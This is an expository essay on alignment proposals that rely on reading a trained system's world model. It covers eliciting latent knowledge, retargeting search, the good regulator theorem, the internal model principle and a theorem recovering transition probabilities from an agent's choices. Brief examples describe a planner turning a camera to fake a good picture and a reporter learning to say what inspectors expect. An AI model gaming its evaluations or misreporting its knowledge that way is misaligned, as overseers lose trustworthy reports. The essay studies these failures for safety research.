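# Alignment strategies that rely on extracting a trained system's world model

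## World models and the strategies that would reuse them

In artificial intelligence, a world model is information inside a system that could be used to predict the consequences of actions or events. Several proposals for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, assume that a capable system will learn such a model in training, and that people could then find it, read it and use it for their own purposes. This assumption needs an argument because nobody writes a world model into a modern AI system. Developers design a training process that adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network, often billions of them, until the network does well at its task. Anything the network has learned about the world is stored somewhere in those weights.

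Before a warehouse robot adds a box to a shelf, it has to predict whether the shelf will fall. The robot's *policy* is the rule that maps its observations, and any goal its operators give it, to its next action. Given the goal "put this pallet away" and a camera picture of a leaning shelf, the policy might output "drive on to the next bay". The *transition function*, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, is a fact about the warehouse: the probability of each next state $s'$, given the current state $s$ and the action $a$. For a loaded shelf with a cracked bracket, the probability that the shelf falls might be 0.30 if the robot adds a box and 0.02 if it waits. *Activations* are the values that the robot's network computes internally while it processes an input such as a camera picture. They vary with the input, whereas the network's weights are fixed once training ends.

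### Three senses of the phrase

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous". Zhu lists dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators among its uses, and adds that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. For alignment, the most important distinction is between state representations, predictive models and causal models.

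A *state representation* is an internal encoding of the current state of the world. Researchers usually look for one with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property of the world from a network's activations. Suppose a probe on the robot's activations always correctly detects that the shelf is loaded and the bracket is cracked. This doesn't tell us what would happen if another box were added. A state representation on its own is at most one part of a world model, though many papers call it a world model.

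A *predictive model* of dynamics supplies the missing part, the 0.30 and the 0.02. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in this sense, defining a world model as any approximation $\hat{P}$ of the transition function whose error stays within a bound, $|\hat{P} - P| \le \epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.05, a robot whose true chance of a fall is 0.30 has a world model of that transition if its model predicts 0.27, but not if it predicts 0.50. *World model*, a reference page on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), argues that a useful definition has to allow some error because no agent could hold a perfect copy of its surroundings. Where the next state depends only on the present state and the action, one-step predictions are also enough to work out longer plans, since one can feed each prediction into the next.

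*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes an agent's *belief* from its *world-model*. The belief is a probability distribution over the present state of the world, and it changes with every observation. The world-model consists of a rule for how states produce observations and a rule for how actions change states, and it stays fixed as the belief changes. A world-model can be inaccurate. In Levine's example, a delivery drone has a world-model even though its map wrongly marks a highway as the drop-off point.

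A *causal model* also predicts what happens when someone intervenes from outside to change one variable. Suppose a failing bracket bends and creaks at the same instant. The robot's predictive model can give the exact probability of bending and creaking together, for every load and every action, without showing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that almost any table of transition probabilities is compatible with either direction of cause between two variables that change at the same moment. If a worker then stops the creak by wrapping the joint in foam, a causal model predicts that the shelf is exactly as likely to fall as before, while a model that only records how creaks and falls go together might predict that the shelf is safe. The difference between the predictive and causal models is one of degree, because a predictive model already covers the effects of the robot's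 own actions, which are causal facts of a kind.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a system from outside. In neural network research, it usually means changing a network's activations or weights to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

### What the strategies propose

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem of getting at latent knowledge, which is information that a system has and uses but does not report. The proposal is to train a *reporter*, a component that answers people's questions from the system's internal state. Suppose planning software picks whichever actions lead to the best-looking camera picture of a loaded shelf. A plan that turns the camera to a different, sound shelf can score as well as a plan that keeps the loaded shelf up. With a reporter, people could ask whether the loaded shelf is still standing, without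 following every detail of the plan or continually adding cameras to check the existing ones.

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes *retargeting an internal search*. The proposal assumes that training produces an internal search, a process that generates candidate plans, evaluates them against a goal and selects one. It also assumes that the system has an internal concept of something people would want it to aim at, such as what its user intends. Researchers would find both and make the concept the search's goal. This is meant to avoid having to solve inner alignment, the problem of making sure that the goal a system acquires in training is the one its trainers meant. Wentworth acknowledges that somebody still has to choose the right target, and does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

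*Extraction for outside use* would separate the world model from the system that learned it. People could consult the model like a reference work or run ordinary planning software on it, without having to trust an agent with its own aims. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis (2023) argues that a perfect reading of a system's world model would probably suffice for alignment. Ruthenis also thinks this is more realistic than reading the system's goals and rules of thumb as well, partly because the world model should be a separate module built from concepts that people recognize. *Research Agenda*, a later proposal for building standalone world models, is cautiously optimistic about getting an "inert" model with no agent on top, but grants that the process of building such a useful model could itself be dangerous.

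Richens and colleagues note that several safety proposals need an accurate predictive model of the setting in which an AI system acts, either to check that its plans are safe or to predict how people will respond to them. An engineer could write down the physics of a shelf by hand in an afternoon, but nobody could do the same for a hospital or an economy. Richens and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect that AI systems will become capable in such complex settings faster than people can learn to model them. If a system has already learned a model of its setting, people might be able to extract and use it.

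### Five steps

Different as the strategies are, each needs the same things to be true of the system:

1. **A model is present.** The information from which one could predict consequences is there at all, in the system's behaviour or its internals.
2. **It can be located.** Researchers, or a training procedure acting for them, can pick out the activations or weights that carry it.
3. **Its concepts can be matched to ours.** Some translation exists between the model's variables and the terms in which people ask questions and set goals. The set of variables and concepts in which a model describes the world is its *ontology*.
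4. **It can be read truthfully.** The read-out, the procedure that turns internal state or behaviour into statements people can use, delivers what the model implies. It does not deliver what people expect to hear.
5. **It can be reused.** The model still works when people apply it to a purpose other than the one the system learned it for.

It is easy to slide from one step to the next, and the robot shows why one should not.

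A robot could have a world model that nobody can locate. It might stock shelves very well through thousands of separate habits in its network, such as approaching racks near the loading door more slowly or putting a lighter load on any shelf that throws a certain kind of shadow. Someone who gave the robot enough carefully chosen jobs and recorded what it did could work out the odds of a fall from its choices alone. Richens and colleagues prove that this kind of inference is possible for an idealized class of agents. Still, there may be no group of activations that represents those odds. Levine makes the same point about a related theorem, which "says nothing about how, or whether, that model is represented inside the agent".

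Or suppose researchers do find the place. When they raise a certain group of activations, the robot backs away from sound shelves, just as they predicted. But the group tracks a blend of floor vibration, air temperature and hours since the last delivery. The blend predicts falls better than any inspector does, and no part of it corresponds to "the bracket is cracked". *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report by Christiano and colleagues, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The mapping can be easy. Christiano and colleagues describe a system whose model records what occupies every point in space, so a simple loop over the points can locate an object. Whether every good predictor has a translation of this sort is an open question, and Levine raises the possibility of a mind whose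 concepts ours cannot express at all.

Training a read-out can fail to find a translation even when one exists. Suppose the robot's network contains a clean counterpart to "this shelf will fall", and engineers train a read-out on shelves that human inspectors have labelled from camera pictures. A read-out that translates the network's own estimate will fit those labels, but so will one that computes what an inspector would say on seeing the picture. The two agree on every shelf the inspectors got right. They give different answers when the crack is at the back of the bracket, where the camera cannot see it, and these are the shelves the read-out was meant for. Christiano and colleagues add that if the inspectors ever make a mistake, training will favour the read-out that copies the mistake.

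Finally, the engineers may get true answers that do not carry over to a new job. Suppose the read-out gives the right odds of falling for every shelf, and the manager, who sees that creaking shelves are the ones that fall, orders foam for all the joints. The foam reduces the creaking, but the shelves keep falling, because the manager needed a causal model and had a predictive one. Reuse can also fail because what the system learned is too closely fitted to its old goal. In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader uses the example of Stockfish, a chess program. Its search could be pointed at any objective, but its shortcuts for judging positions are good only for winning. If the search were pointed at keeping as many pawns as possible, most of what made it fast would be useless. A robot with excellent shortcuts for keeping shelves up might be just as little help to a crew that wants to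 bring them down in a safe order.

The strategies depend on these steps to different degrees. Eliciting latent knowledge depends mostly on truthful reading. Nobody has to locate the model by hand, since training is supposed to connect the reporter to the right computations. Retargeting needs only the concepts that go into the goal, so it can leave most of the model unread. But it also needs an internal search, and the concept has to be exactly right. A search aimed at "the inspector will think the shelf is safe" fails in the same way as the bad read-out. Extraction probably requires the most, because once people have taken the model out of the system, they have to understand all the parts they intend to use.

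### Why a proof of existence appeals

A *necessity theorem* is a result that any system meeting a given standard of performance must contain a model in a defined sense. The usual standard for agents is a *failure rate* $\delta$, which is the gap between the best achievable chance of reaching a goal and the agent's own chance, as a fraction of the best achievable chance. If the best possible robot would finish a stocking job 90 per cent of the time and this one finishes it 81 per cent of the time, its failure rate on that job is 0.1. A necessity theorem for the warehouse would be that if a robot keeps its failure rate below some figure over a varied enough set of jobs, its policy determines the odds of a fall to within a known error. The good regulator theorem and the internal model principle are older, similar results from control theory, and the theorem of Richens and colleagues is a recent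 one for agents that pursue goals.

A *selection theorem* is a result about what kind of system a given selection pressure, such as training, will produce. For the robot, it might be that a certain network will develop a separate component that predicts falls after a certain number of jobs. Levine gives an informal argument of this type from economics: an agent with circular preferences will pay to trade its way round the circle and end up poorer, so competition may over time favour agents that behave as if they were maximizing something. A necessity theorem doesn't describe what training does. Measurement can partly make up for this, since engineers who have checked that a robot meets the standard can apply the theorem without knowing how the robot got there. But measuring performance won't show them how the model is arranged inside.

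People who favour these strategies have good reason to want a necessity theorem. Without one, they could spend years working on probes and reporters to find a world model that is not there. The theorem of Richens and colleagues holds whatever the agent's architecture and training, so it should still apply as network designs change, provided that its assumptions about the agent and its environment hold. The guaranteed accuracy of the model also rises as the agent gets better at long chains of goals. This is encouraging for safety work, where the usual fear is that more capable systems will be harder to understand. Richens and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and call for methods that would extract such models at scale.

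Even if a theorem guarantees that an agent has a world model, a probe that fails to find one isn't necessarily a bad probe, and the researcher doesn't necessarily need a better one. The guarantee of Richens and colleagues concerns the agent's policy, and they say explicitly that they prove nothing about how the agent uses the model. For the robot that runs on thousands of habits, the theorem could hold and the probe could still be right to find nothing.

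## What control theory proves about a regulator's internal model

Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a system in a desired condition, such as a room at 20 °C or an aircraft on course, despite outside disturbances. The part that does this is called the regulator, or controller. Two results from the 1970s, the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle, seem to prove that any successful regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. Biologists, psychologists and roboticists still cite them for this claim. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, counts over 1,700 citations for the first result, but adds that people dispute whether the original paper shows what its title claims.

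### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that regulating a system requires building a model of it. With that result, an engineer managing the traffic around an airport could start by building a model without worrying that the work might be wasted.

In their set-up, $S$ is what happens in the system, $R$ is what the regulator does, and the two together fix an outcome $Z = \psi(R, S)$. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, $S$ covers things like the bird's flight, $R$ is the hunter's response, and $Z$ is a hit or a miss. Conant and Ashby first define good regulation in the natural way, as keeping the outcome inside a set of good outcomes. For the proof they switch to a different standard, the entropy of the outcome:

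$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and an optimal regulator is one that makes it as small as possible.

Suppose a warehouse bracket is sound on half of days and cracked on the rest, and a box placed on a cracked bracket always brings the shelf down. A robot adds a box on sound days and tosses a coin on cracked days to decide whether to add one or wait. The shelf then falls a quarter of the time, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.81 bits. If the robot always waits on cracked days, the shelf never falls and the entropy is zero. The proof shows more generally that whenever a regulator responds to the same system state with a mixture of actions that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by shifting probability towards the outcome that is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore mixes only actions that lead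 to the same outcome, so choosing a single action for each system state doesn't raise the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator is then a function $h: S \to R$, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

This result is much weaker than the claim in the paper's title. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not functions of the system, but dismiss them as "unnecessarily complex". Low entropy also doesn't imply success, since a robot that knocked every shelf down would have an outcome entropy of zero.

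The bigger problem is that a function can be constant. In the bracket example, a robot that never adds a box to anything is also optimal, and its action is a function of the bracket's condition only in the sense that it is the same in both conditions. Thobani makes this point with a golf putter in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. The ground slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator holds the putter at some arbitrary angle, say 63 degrees. It regulates perfectly and is a deterministic function of where the hole is, but nobody would say it models the hole's location.

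### Wentworth's repair

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) objects that the original proof also lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that copied its input to its output would count as a model. If the regulator instead has imperfect data and maximizes expected utility, its output need depend only on the posterior, the probabilities a Bayesian reasoner would assign to the system's possible states after seeing the data. This proves only that the regulator behaves as if it first computed the posterior, and it might never actually do so.

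To get a model inside the regulator, Wentworth splits the data into two rounds. The regulator receives the first round and keeps a summary, $M$. It then receives the second round, which determines its task, and must act using only $M$ and the new data. Wentworth requires that the regulator act optimally, that $M$ hold as little information as optimal action allows, and that the possible tasks vary enough that, for any two different posteriors, the best action differs on at least one task.

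The robot might inspect a bracket in the morning, write itself a note, and get its orders at noon. If its only order is to add a box whenever the chance of a crack is below 10 per cent, the note can be a single yes or no. If the orders vary, and some boxes are urgent enough to justify a greater risk than others, a 12 per cent chance of a crack needs a different note from a 15 per cent chance, because some order will be worth carrying out at 12 per cent but not at 15. With enough kinds of order, every difference in the probability matters to some order, so the note has to determine the probability exactly. Since the note holds no more than it must, two mornings that give the same probability get the same note. The notes therefore match the posterior probabilities one to one, though the robot can write them in any code.

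This addresses the case of the putter, because a constant summary would fail on some later task. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) extends the original theorem in another direction by letting chance affect the outcome as well as the system and the regulator.

The result doesn't seem to establish that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use models of their environments, although one reader of Wentworth's post took it to. Trained networks are not optimal, and ordinary training doesn't force them to store only the minimum information they need. The summary is also a belief in Levine's sense, not a world-model. It would include a world-model only if the unknown $S$ covered the laws by which the system changes and the later tasks depended on those laws.

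### The internal model principle

The second result is directly about dynamics. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) states informally that a good controller contains a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it has to track.

In a car's cruise control, for example, a controller that reacts only to the current error in speed will settle slightly below the set speed on a hill, because at exactly the set speed it would add no throttle. Engineers therefore include an integrator, which keeps a running total of past errors. Once the speed is right, the error is zero and the total stops changing, which holds the throttle at the level that exactly offsets the slope. The total is larger on a steeper hill and stays constant while the slope does, so it is a very simple model of the hill.

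Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, removed the engineering detail and stated the principle for abstract machines. Let $X$ be the set of states of the whole world, with controller and environment taken together. A map $\alpha: X \to X$ gives the world's next state, and a projection $\gamma: X \to C$ picks out the controller's part of a world state. $K \subseteq X$ is the set of good states. The environment follows a rule of its own, and $E \subseteq X$ contains one world state for each state of the environment, namely the one that goes with it once regulation has settled down. The map $\alpha$ never leads out of $E$. The theorem then needs three conditions:

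- **Feedback.** Inside $K$, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. If $x$ and $x'$ are good states and $\gamma(x) = \gamma(x')$, then $\gamma(\alpha(x)) = \gamma(\alpha(x'))$. The idea is that a controller driven by errors receives no signal when there is no error.
- **Regulation.** Every state in $E$ is good, so $E \subseteq K$.
- **Observability.** Any two different states in $E$ eventually lead to different controller states. Someone who watched the controller for long enough could work out where the world had started.

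To prove this, take a controller state $c$ that occurs in $K$, choose any good world state $x$ with $\gamma(x) = c$, and define $\alpha_C(c) = \gamma(\alpha(x))$. The feedback condition guarantees that every choice of $x$ gives the same result. So the controller has its own dynamics, and they track the world's in that $\alpha_C(\gamma(x)) = \gamma(\alpha(x))$ for every $x$ in $K$.

Suppose that two states in $E$ share a controller state. By feedback, their successors share one too. The successors are still in $E$, and therefore in $K$, so the same argument applies to them and to every later pair. The two original states never lead to different controller states, so by observability they must be the same state. This makes $\gamma$ injective on $E$, meaning that different settled states of the environment have different controller states. One can therefore infer the environment's state from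 the controller's, run $\alpha_C$ forward, and infer what the environment will do next.

### An agent on a ring

Picture twelve squares in a circle, numbered from 0 to 11. A target moves one square clockwise at every step. An agent waits where it is until the target lands on its square, and from then on moves with it. With the target on square $i$ and the agent on square $j$, and counting round from 11 to 0,

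$$\alpha(i, j) = \begin{cases} (i+1,\; j+1) & \text{if } i = j \\ (i+1,\; j) & \text{if } i \neq j \end{cases}$$

If the target starts on 1 and the agent on 3, the world passes through (1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 3), (4, 4), (5, 5) and so on. The good states are those with $i = j$, and the projection $\gamma$ gives the agent's square.

All three conditions hold. Among the good states, the agent's current square determines its next one, so the feedback condition holds. The settled states are the twelve pairs $(i, i)$. All are good, and each has the agent on a different square, so they can be distinguished immediately. The theorem therefore implies that the agent has the dynamics $\alpha_C(j) = j + 1$, an exact copy of the target's. The internal model consists of the agent's own position and its rule of stepping forward.

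But the match fails outside the good states. In state (1, 3), someone who read the target's position off the agent would conclude that the target was on 3 and about to move to 4, when it is on 1 and about to move to 2. The theorem covers only states in which regulation is working, but people who want to check an AI system's plans probably care most about states in which things have gone wrong. The agent's dynamics also don't show what would happen if the agent acted differently, because $\alpha_C$ does not take an action as input, unlike the transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$.

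### Where the model is

The proof doesn't identify a component inside the controller as the model, although the principle's name suggests there is one. It starts from $\gamma$, which somebody has to supply and which already fixes the boundary between controller and environment. The "model" is then the set of controller states that occur while regulation works, together with the rule that takes one state to the next. If $\gamma$ gave all of a neural network's activations and the conditions held, the theorem would imply that the activations as a whole mirror the environment, which doesn't help a researcher find the relevant ones. The researcher could try letting $\gamma$ give a single layer instead, but would have to guess the layer and check the conditions again.

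*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) goes through the principle's assumptions one at a time and comes to a similar view. It defines a model as a map between two systems that exists in the designer's description of them, and contrasts this with an explicit internal model, which is an actual mechanism in the controller. It also shows that most of the assumptions support only a weaker conclusion, that the controller gives a simplified picture of the entire settled system, including itself. Getting a model of the environment alone requires a further assumption, that each settled state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to motivate. On the ring, it would fail for an agent that could follow the target indefinitely either on the same square or one square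 behind. The agent's position would then only narrow the target's position down to two squares.

Even an exact match might be unreadable, since injectivity requires only that different environment states correspond to different controller states. If the agent on the ring stored its position in encrypted form, every square would still have its own code and the theorem would still hold. An observer could compile a table of codes for twelve squares by watching for a while, but a hospital or an economy has too many states for that, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a quicker way to translate them.

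### Thobani's objection

Thobani argues that the principle's notion of a model is so broad that it includes things that plainly are not models. In one of his examples, the controller is a bicycle's suspension spring and the environment is the terrain under the front wheel. The environment's state consists of the height of the ground and the amount by which that height is about to change. He stipulates that this change halves at each step until it drops below a threshold, after which the ground is level. Regulation counts as perfect when the bicycle is level.

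Each terrain height compresses the spring to a different length, so the spring's state is an injective function of the terrain's. Because the terrain follows a fixed rule, the spring's state does too. All the conditions of the principle hold, but the spring mirrors the terrain only because the terrain pushes on it. Nothing uses the spring's length to predict the terrain, and one could not take the spring off the bicycle and run it to find out what terrain comes next.

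Thobani uses the example of a rock on a beach to argue that it is not enough to require that the environment have no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. The waves alternate between high and low. A high first wave throws the rock permanently up the beach, while a low one drags it permanently down to the seabed. The rock also contains a clock, in the form of some regular pattern of radiation. After the first wave, the sea no longer affects the rock, but the rock's location still records whether that wave was high or low, and its clock records how many have come since. If being on the beach at an even time or on the seabed at an odd time counts as a high-wave state, and the other combinations count as low-wave states, the rock's states match the waves perfectly.

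Thobani argues that a person could use the rock to predict the waves only if they could tell which group the rock is in without looking at the sea, and that in general this would require an infinitely long list of clock states. His example is slightly too simple to show this, because checking whether the time is odd or even is enough. But for an environment with a more complicated rule, finding the right grouping could take as much work as modelling the environment from scratch.

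As a remedy, Thobani proposes that a model must make predictions about its target, and that either the controller or a person must use them, the controller to guide its own actions. The model may also need to be able to run without input from the world, although he thinks this can be a matter of degree. If he is right, satisfying the principle is no evidence that a system has a model in this fuller sense, and he calls for a new principle that would prove when an agent needs one.

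### What defenders can say

The controller doesn't control anything in either of Thobani's examples. The bicycle ends up level because the ground does, and the rock has nothing to regulate. The original version of the principle, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, is stricter. It applies to regulators that keep working when the system's parameters change slightly, and it shows that they need both feedback of the regulated quantity and an internal model. Cruise control meets this standard because its integrator settles at the right throttle whether the car is full or empty. It arguably passes Thobani's test too, because the integrator's stored total sets the throttle.

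So a defender can say that the abstract version requires too little of a controller, and that the principle should require actual regulation. This seems right for the systems that control engineers build. But anyone applying the stricter principle to a trained network would first have to show that the network meets its conditions, and Thobani points out that people who cite the principle in other fields rarely check whether those conditions hold.

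Another defence is to accept trivial models and deny that they are a problem. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) drop the requirement that the controller run on its own. They start from a set of joint states of agent and environment that lies inside the good set and that the pair never leaves. When the agent is in internal state $x$, an observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that occur with $x$ in that set. They prove that these beliefs update consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every environment state that the old belief and the reading allow. An observer can therefore interpret every good regulator as having a model, even if the regulator sees only part of its environment.

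This includes a doorstop, which has only one internal state. Its only "belief" is that the world is somewhere in the chosen set, and that belief never changes. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective whose beliefs change with every clue, and they expect most systems of interest to fall in between. On this view, the spring and the rock are near the doorstop's end of the range. Baltieri and colleagues show that the controllers covered by the internal model principle are also a limited case, because one can interpret them as Bayesian reasoners whose conclusions never depend on what they observe.

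This defence creates serious problems for anyone who hopes to extract a model. The observer chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and the set of joint states, so a different observer could attribute different beliefs to the same machine. The larger problem is that the observer must know how the environment behaves before working out the machine's beliefs, and people hoped to learn this from the machine.

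### Noise, chance and action

Even where the abstract principle isn't trivial, few real controllers meet its conditions exactly. The error usually shrinks without reaching zero. Baltieri and colleagues add that a controller in a noisy environment, allowed some margin of error around its target, has to keep reacting to stay within that margin. It then succeeds without running on its own, which violates the feedback condition. Small errors can't safely be treated as zero in a chaotic system, because they grow.

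The principle also assumes that nothing happens by chance. If the target on the ring moved left or right at random, no controller could stay with it without watching it. Wonham's controller copies the way its environment unfolds but cannot respond to anything unexpected, whereas Conant and Ashby's regulator can respond to random events, though without a model of how they unfold.

The controller also doesn't have to affect its environment. Two accurate clocks in different towns satisfy the principle, so each is a "model" of the other. If someone stops one clock, the other keeps running and no longer matches it.

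One way to bring action in is to ask what an observer could learn about the world from the controller's next move. Suppose the observer knows which square the agent will occupy next from every state of the ring, but doesn't know how the target moves. From (3, 3) the agent goes to 4, which leaves twelve possible next states, one for each square the target might be on. If the observer also knows that the agent never loses the target once it has caught it, only (4, 4) is possible, so the target must have moved to 4. From (1, 3) the agent stays on 3, and the observer learns nothing about where the target went. This version is still deterministic, and it is closer to a definition of what a controller's behaviour reveals than to a theorem. Still, the observer did not need to know the target's rule in advance, only that the agent would succeed. The theorem of Richens and colleagues uses a quantitative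 version of this kind of assumption, for agents that pursue many goals in a stochastic world.

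## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

On the ring, an observer who knew that the agent would keep hold of its target could work out the target's movements from the agent's. Richens and colleagues do something similar for agents that take on many different goals in a world governed partly by chance. They give the agent a series of either-or goals, record which option it pursues each time, and calculate the transition function from these choices, without needing to look inside the agent's network.

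The theorem bears on an old dispute about whether an agent needs a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that agents could behave intelligently by simply reacting to what they sense. Many later systems are similarly "model-free", meaning that their designers train them to act without building in a component that predicts. Richens and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently general model-free agent has learned a model anyway, in the sense that its policy determines one.

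### The world and the agent

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in, the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the transition function never changes. Every state must also be reachable from every other. In the warehouse, this means the robot can always get a fallen shelf back up. This assumption rules out irreversible accidents, which are the ones a safety check would most need to predict.

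The simplest goals are to be in one of a set of states now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is several of these in a fixed order, and its *depth* is the number it contains. A composite goal is a set of sequential goals, any of which counts as success. One example in the paper is a maintenance robot that can either carry out a fixed series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot picks whichever is more likely to succeed, so its choice reflects the odds of both.

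The agent itself is a deterministic policy that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. For every composite goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$, its failure rate can be at most $\delta$:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi, \psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi', \psi)$$

This is purely a condition on performance, so the agent doesn't need consistent preferences.

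### An either-or question

Suppose an observer wants to know the chance $P$ that a loaded shelf with a cracked bracket falls when the robot adds a box. The true figure is 0.30, but the observer doesn't know this. The observer gives the robot a goal with two halves:

- turn left, then add a box to a shelf in this condition ten times, with **at most** $k$ falls; or
- turn right, then make the same ten attempts, with **more than** $k$ falls.

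The turn commits the robot to one half of the goal, though any two different actions could serve this purpose. The turn is the only decision that matters, because the robot cannot influence the number of falls afterwards. It has no deadline and can always return a shelf to its starting condition, so it can be sure of completing ten attempts, each with an independent 0.30 chance of a fall. The best achievable chance of satisfying each half is therefore a binomial probability.

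| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ falls (left) | Chance of more than $k$ falls (right) | Better turn | Turns allowed if $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | right | right |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | right | right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | right | either |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | left | either |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | left | left |

The observer asks the question for each $k$ in turn and notes the first value, $k^*$, at which the robot turns left. A perfect robot switches at $k^* = 3$, and dividing 3 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.30. (The paper's algorithm first subtracts a half from $k^*$, which makes little difference when there are many attempts.) A robot with a failure rate of up to 0.5 can take the worse half whenever that half is at least 50% as likely to succeed as the better one. It might therefore switch anywhere from 2 to 4, giving an estimate between 0.2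 and 0.4.

The observer can stop once the robot turns, so no shelf needs to fall. These questions also rule out the trivial regulators that were a problem for the good regulator theorem. A robot that always turned left would do very badly at $k = 0$, and one that always turned right could never succeed at $k = 10$, since ten attempts can't produce more than ten falls.

### How large the error can be

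Let $N$ be the number of attempts and $X$ the number of falls. The robot can turn left at $k^*$ only if $P(X \le k^*)$ is at least $1-\delta$ times $P(X > k^*)$. At $k^* - 1$ it turned right, which gives a matching condition in the other direction. Rearranged, the two conditions are

$$P(X \le k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(X \ge k^*) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

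For a perfect agent the right-hand side is one half, so $k^*$ is a median of the number of falls. At $\delta = 0.5$ it is one third, which lets $k^*$ drift away from the middle but not far into either tail. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, a standard limit on how much probability can lie far from the mean, turns this into a limit on distance:

$$|k^* - NP| \le \sqrt{\frac{NP(1-P)}{1-\delta}}$$

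Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for getting back to the shelf and adding a box and one for the outcome. The opening turn is one more, so $N$ attempts need a goal of depth $n = 2N + 1$. Dividing by $N$ and substituting gives the bound in the theorem:

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $n = 101$, which allows fifty attempts, and $\delta = 0.5$, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true chance of a fall if that chance is 0.5. An agent that achieved only a tenth of the best possible chance of success would give the same guarantee at depth $n = 501$. Richens and colleagues stress that even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it keeps its failure rate below 1 on long enough goals.

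For a perfect agent, the bound reduces to $\sqrt{P(1-P)/N}$, which is also the standard deviation of the proportion of falls in $N$ real attempts. Asking the agent about fifty attempts therefore guarantees an estimate about as accurate as one from making fifty real attempts. Nearly perfect agents do better than this bound, because for small $\delta$ and large $n$ the error shrinks as $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ plus a term in $1/n$.

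### Rare events

With the same depth and failure rate, a transition with $P = 0.01$ can be estimated only to within about 0.02, twice its own size. Even a perfect robot would give an estimate at or near zero. The chance of no falls in fifty attempts is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61, so the robot turns left for every $k$, exactly as it would if the shelf could never fall. The same happens whenever the chance of a fall is below about 1.4 per cent. To guarantee an error of at most half the true value, the robot would have to keep its failure rate to 0.5 on goals of depth 1,585, or nearly 16,000 if the chance of a fall were one in a thousand.

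This matters because serious accidents are usually rare. A manager deciding whether people can work under the shelves needs to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand, and a margin of 0.02 is too wide for that. The robot can also do well on ordinary jobs without knowing the difference. If it ignores a hazard that spoils one job in a thousand, it loses only about a thousandth of its successes, far less than a failure rate of 0.5 permits. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) suggests that agents may need high accuracy only on the transitions that decide whether a task succeeds. If so, people could expect an extracted model to be accurate where the agent's tasks depended on it, but should be wary of relying on it elsewhere.

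Better questions might help, because the failure rate is relative. An agent that settles for a 0.001 chance of success when it could have had 0.01 has a failure rate of 0.9. Suppose the observer knows that a certain door opens on exactly half of all tries. A perfect robot offered a choice between one fall in one attempt and seven openings in a row will choose the fall, since 0.01 is more than $0.5^7$, or about 0.008. It will choose six openings in a row, at about 0.016, over the fall. These two choices, on goals of depth 15 at most, place the risk between 0.008 and 0.016. But to learn about an accident this way, the observer has to make causing the accident one of the robot's goals.

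### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each length. They then queried the agents using a simpler algorithm, in which the agent chooses between an unbroken run of one outcome and an unbroken run of its opposite, such as two falls or five safe loads.

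At every depth and every amount of training, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the mean error was 0.066 with questions of depth 10 and 0.031 with questions of depth 200 or more. For agents trained on 500 steps, it never fell below 0.155. As training improved the agents, the mean error fell roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the greatest depth at which an agent's *average* failure rate stayed within 0.04.

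Asking the same agent deeper questions reduced the error at first, but the error barely changed between depths 200 and 600, presumably because the remaining error came from what the agent itself had not learned. An agent trained on 500 steps has seen each of the hundred combinations of state and action only five times on average.

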